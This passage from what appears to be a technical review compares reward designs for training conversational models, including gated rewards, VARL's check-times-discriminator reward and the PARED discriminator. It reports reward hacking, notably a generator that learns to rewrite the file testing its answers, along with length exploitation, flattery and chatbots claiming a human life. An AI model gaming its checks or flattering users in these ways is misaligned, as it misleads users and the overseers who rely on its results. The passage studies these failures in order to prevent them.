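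*CONCUR* (2026), which trains one model on several tasks including writing, uses a softer gate. A judge scores how well a response meets the task's criteria, and if that score is below 0.5, the reward model's score is capped at the judge's score. For example, if the judge gives 0.3, a 0.9 from the reward model counts as 0.3.

The best evidence from conversation comes from an agent for emotional support. In *FACES*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged three scores for how well the agent understood the user, then multiplied the result by a score for its support strategy and another for the final reply. They scored 1,829 replies with several formulas and looked at the top quarter under each. With a plain average of all five scores, 2.4% of those top replies were also in the worst quarter for strategy or outcome, compared with none under the multiplied formula.

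That result is limited evidence for multiplication, because the test defined failure by the same two scores that the formula multiplies. Taking the lowest of the five scores also brought the rate to zero. The improvement was much smaller among replies to the same prompt, which are the ones GRPO compares. A failing reply received the highest weight for 14.9% of prompts with the average and 11.1% with multiplication. When every reply to a prompt is poor, GRPO still gives the best of them a positive weight.

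Multiplying many scores also makes the combined reward more sensitive to an error in any one of them. If five scores are all 0.8 and an error halves one of them, their average falls only from 0.8 to 0.72, but their product falls by half. For this reason, Ren and colleagues multiplied only the scores they considered essential. Adding may also work better early in training, when almost every reply fails the gate and the generator would otherwise learn nothing.

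### A correctness check and a discriminator

*Right in the Right Way* multiplies a correctness check by a discriminator's score. Its method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), uses the reward

$$r(x,y)=c(x,y)\,D\big(x,\phi(y)\big)$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the answer is one of the examples, and $\phi(y)$ is the part or summary of the answer that the discriminator receives. The discriminator trains only on generated answers that passed the check, so it can't separate the two groups by spotting failures.

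When a failing answer earns 0, the discriminator's probability $D$ works better than the log-odds, which are useful when the two rewards are added. With the log-odds, a passing answer could earn −2, so the generator could raise its reward by failing.

| Task | Measure | Before | With VARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story writing | Wins against human stories | 2% | 22% |
| Arithmetic with a flawed check | Answers that are truly correct | 20% | 60% |
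| Bug fixing | Programs that pass every test | 50% | 65% |

None of these tasks is dialogue. Story writing comes closest, because its check was a language model choosing between the generated story and a human one. A model trained on that choice alone won slightly more comparisons than VARL, but more than half of its stories were ominous in tone, compared with about a tenth of the human stories. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones. Still, a 22% win rate is far below the 50% that would mean parity with human writers.

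In the arithmetic task, the generator could pass by rewriting the file that tested its answer, and it learned to do this when the test was its only source of reward. With VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell back to about 1%, presumably because the discriminator learned to recognise it once it became common.

A KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model didn't help, and cheating stayed above 96% at every strength tested. *Right in the Right Way* attributes this to the penalty acting on single tokens, but the low weights are a likelier cause, because the token penalties add up, on average, to the penalty for the whole answer. The strongest setting was $\beta=0.01$. If the fine-tuned model cheated as often as the example answers, a tenth of the time, the penalty for cheating every time would be only $0.01\times\ln 10=0.023$, against a reward of 1 for passing. The experiment shows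 that a very weak penalty is a poor substitute for a discriminator, but stronger penalties weren't tested.

In bug fixing, a generator trained on the check alone produced working programs but rewrote most of the code. Training with VARL led to small edits, like those people make. Training on the discriminator alone also led to small edits but did not improve accuracy. The size of an edit is easier to see in the examples than whether the program works. A discriminator trained on good financial advisers might likewise teach an agent to sound like one without improving its advice.

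For bug fixing, adding the two rewards worked about as well as multiplying them. In the arithmetic task, adding them worked worse because a cheating answer still received the reward for passing.

In conversation, it is hard to find a reliable check on whether a response is good. If a reward model is used instead, flattery may pass, and the discriminator will score flattery lower only if the people in its training examples seldom flatter.

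### A discriminator with eight features

The discriminator's input can matter as much as how developers combine its score with other rewards. In VARL's story experiment, a discriminator that received full stories relied on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Training was steadier when the discriminator received summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) reduce each assistant reply to eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. The discriminator in their method, PARED, is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's probability that the reply is one of the examples.

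PARED combines ratings with imitation, although a model supplies the ratings. It rewards the levels and combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness typical of the examples, rather than simply maximizing both.

GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 examples, half for adults and half for children, although the title suggests that people wrote them. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the results. The table shows how often it chose each trained model's replies over the starting model's, excluding ties.

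| Training | Qwen, 3 billion parameters | Gemma, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

PARED did best on Qwen, where directly maximising the two scores undid some of the benefit of fine-tuning, but direct maximisation was clearly ahead on Gemma. PARED's lead over direct preference optimisation on Qwen is also modest, and the margins of error overlap. It's therefore too early to say that matching examples works better than maximising scores.

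It is also unclear why PARED helped. After fine-tuning, Qwen's replies were already close to the examples on the eight features, and PARED moved them slightly further away while the judge's verdicts improved. Using the discriminator to pick the best of 16 replies, without training, brought only a small gain, with the chosen reply beating a random one 58.2% of the time. The discriminator was good at telling examples from generated replies, but as with ADEM, ranking replies from one source was harder.

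The clearest result is that replies grew much longer when Wiliński and colleagues froze the first discriminator, which scored longer replies higher, other things being equal. The fine-tuned Qwen model's replies grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the examples averaged 532. The AUC, which is the probability that the discriminator scores a random example above a random generated reply, fell to 0.076. An AUC of 0.5 would mean the discriminator couldn't tell them apart, so at 0.076 the generated replies outscored the examples they should have resembled about 92% of the time.

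With regular updates to the discriminator, replies averaged about 648 tokens and AUC stayed near 0.54. The win rate was 85.8%, compared with 58.1% for the frozen version. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with win rates of 83.7% for the frozen discriminator and 84.6% for the updated one. A developer who can identify the exploited feature, which is fairly easy with eight named features, may not need to update the discriminator at all. But the discriminator can't detect anything the features leave out, such as an invented holiday or bad financial advice.

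### Which reward to use

The choice depends mostly on what the developers want to measure and what data they have. In every case, imitation training should come first.

| Data available | Goal | Reward to try | Likely failure | Warning sign | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons by careful raters | Helpful replies and sound advice | Ratings-based, with a KL penalty | Padding and sycophancy | The reward rises, but people don't prefer the new replies | Collect comparisons of current replies |
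| Thumbs, hearts and return visits | Users who stay satisfied | Annotators' ratings, with a small weight on user reactions | Flattery and empty goodbyes | User reactions improve while annotators' ratings fall | Cut the weight on user reactions |
| Human conversations without ratings | Sounding like the people in them | Updated discriminator | Surface style, less variety | Length drifts, or AUC falls well below 0.5 | Retrain the discriminator or remove the exploited feature |
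| Good example replies and a reliable check | Correct, natural replies | Check multiplied by discriminator | Cheating the check | The pass rate rises, but a separate, hidden check shows no gain | Repair the check |
| Good example replies and ratings | Good advice in a natural style | Discriminator, gated by ratings | One reward rises at the other's expense | The total rises while one part falls | Raise the minimum rating |

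The first remedy won't always be enough. If raters like flattery, developers need to find different raters or ask a different question. If there are only a few hundred examples, a large discriminator may learn little, as Liu and Lane found with their restaurant agent, but a small one can still help. With 500 examples, fine-tuning followed by PARED won 65.5% of comparisons against the starting model, while fine-tuning alone won 57.9%.

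A company can often check whether its support assistant solved a customer's problem, for example by looking up whether a refund went through. But such a check can miss unclear writing. *Modelling Hierarchical Structure between Dialogue Policy and Natural Language Generator* (2020) used a measure of success for a booking agent that looked only for the requested details in the agent's sentences, which did little to reward clear writing. The training therefore also rewarded each word for being probable under a language model. This reward is close to the imitation term in a KL penalty, and a modern fine-tuned generator with such a penalty will usually write clearly without further help. Developers should therefore start with the outcome check and the penalty, and add a discriminator trained on the best staff's conversations only if the replies become stilted. The warning sign is customers who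 return with a problem that the check had recorded as solved.

For a companion chatbot, heart reactions and long chats are plentiful signals, but using them as rewards can encourage flattery. A discriminator trained on human chat would reward the agent for claiming to have pets or a job. Annotators' ratings should therefore get most of the weight in the combined reward, and a reply that is dishonest about being from a machine should fail however charming it is. If the agent is still dull, developers can add a discriminator whose reference replies contain no claims to a human life. They should track how often the agent agrees with false or harmful claims, and test this separately for vulnerable users.

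In a user simulator, most of the reward should come from the discriminator, because quality ratings would make the simulated users too polite and too clear. The simulator still has to convey its request and avoid acting like an assistant, so these requirements can serve as gates, much as Gul and colleagues used their quality term. A newly trained discriminator provides a stricter test than the one used in training, and comparing message lengths with those of real users is an easy early check. But the simulator's purpose is to improve another agent. If that agent gets better with simulated users and not with real ones, the simulator is still missing something, even if every detector classifies its messages as human.
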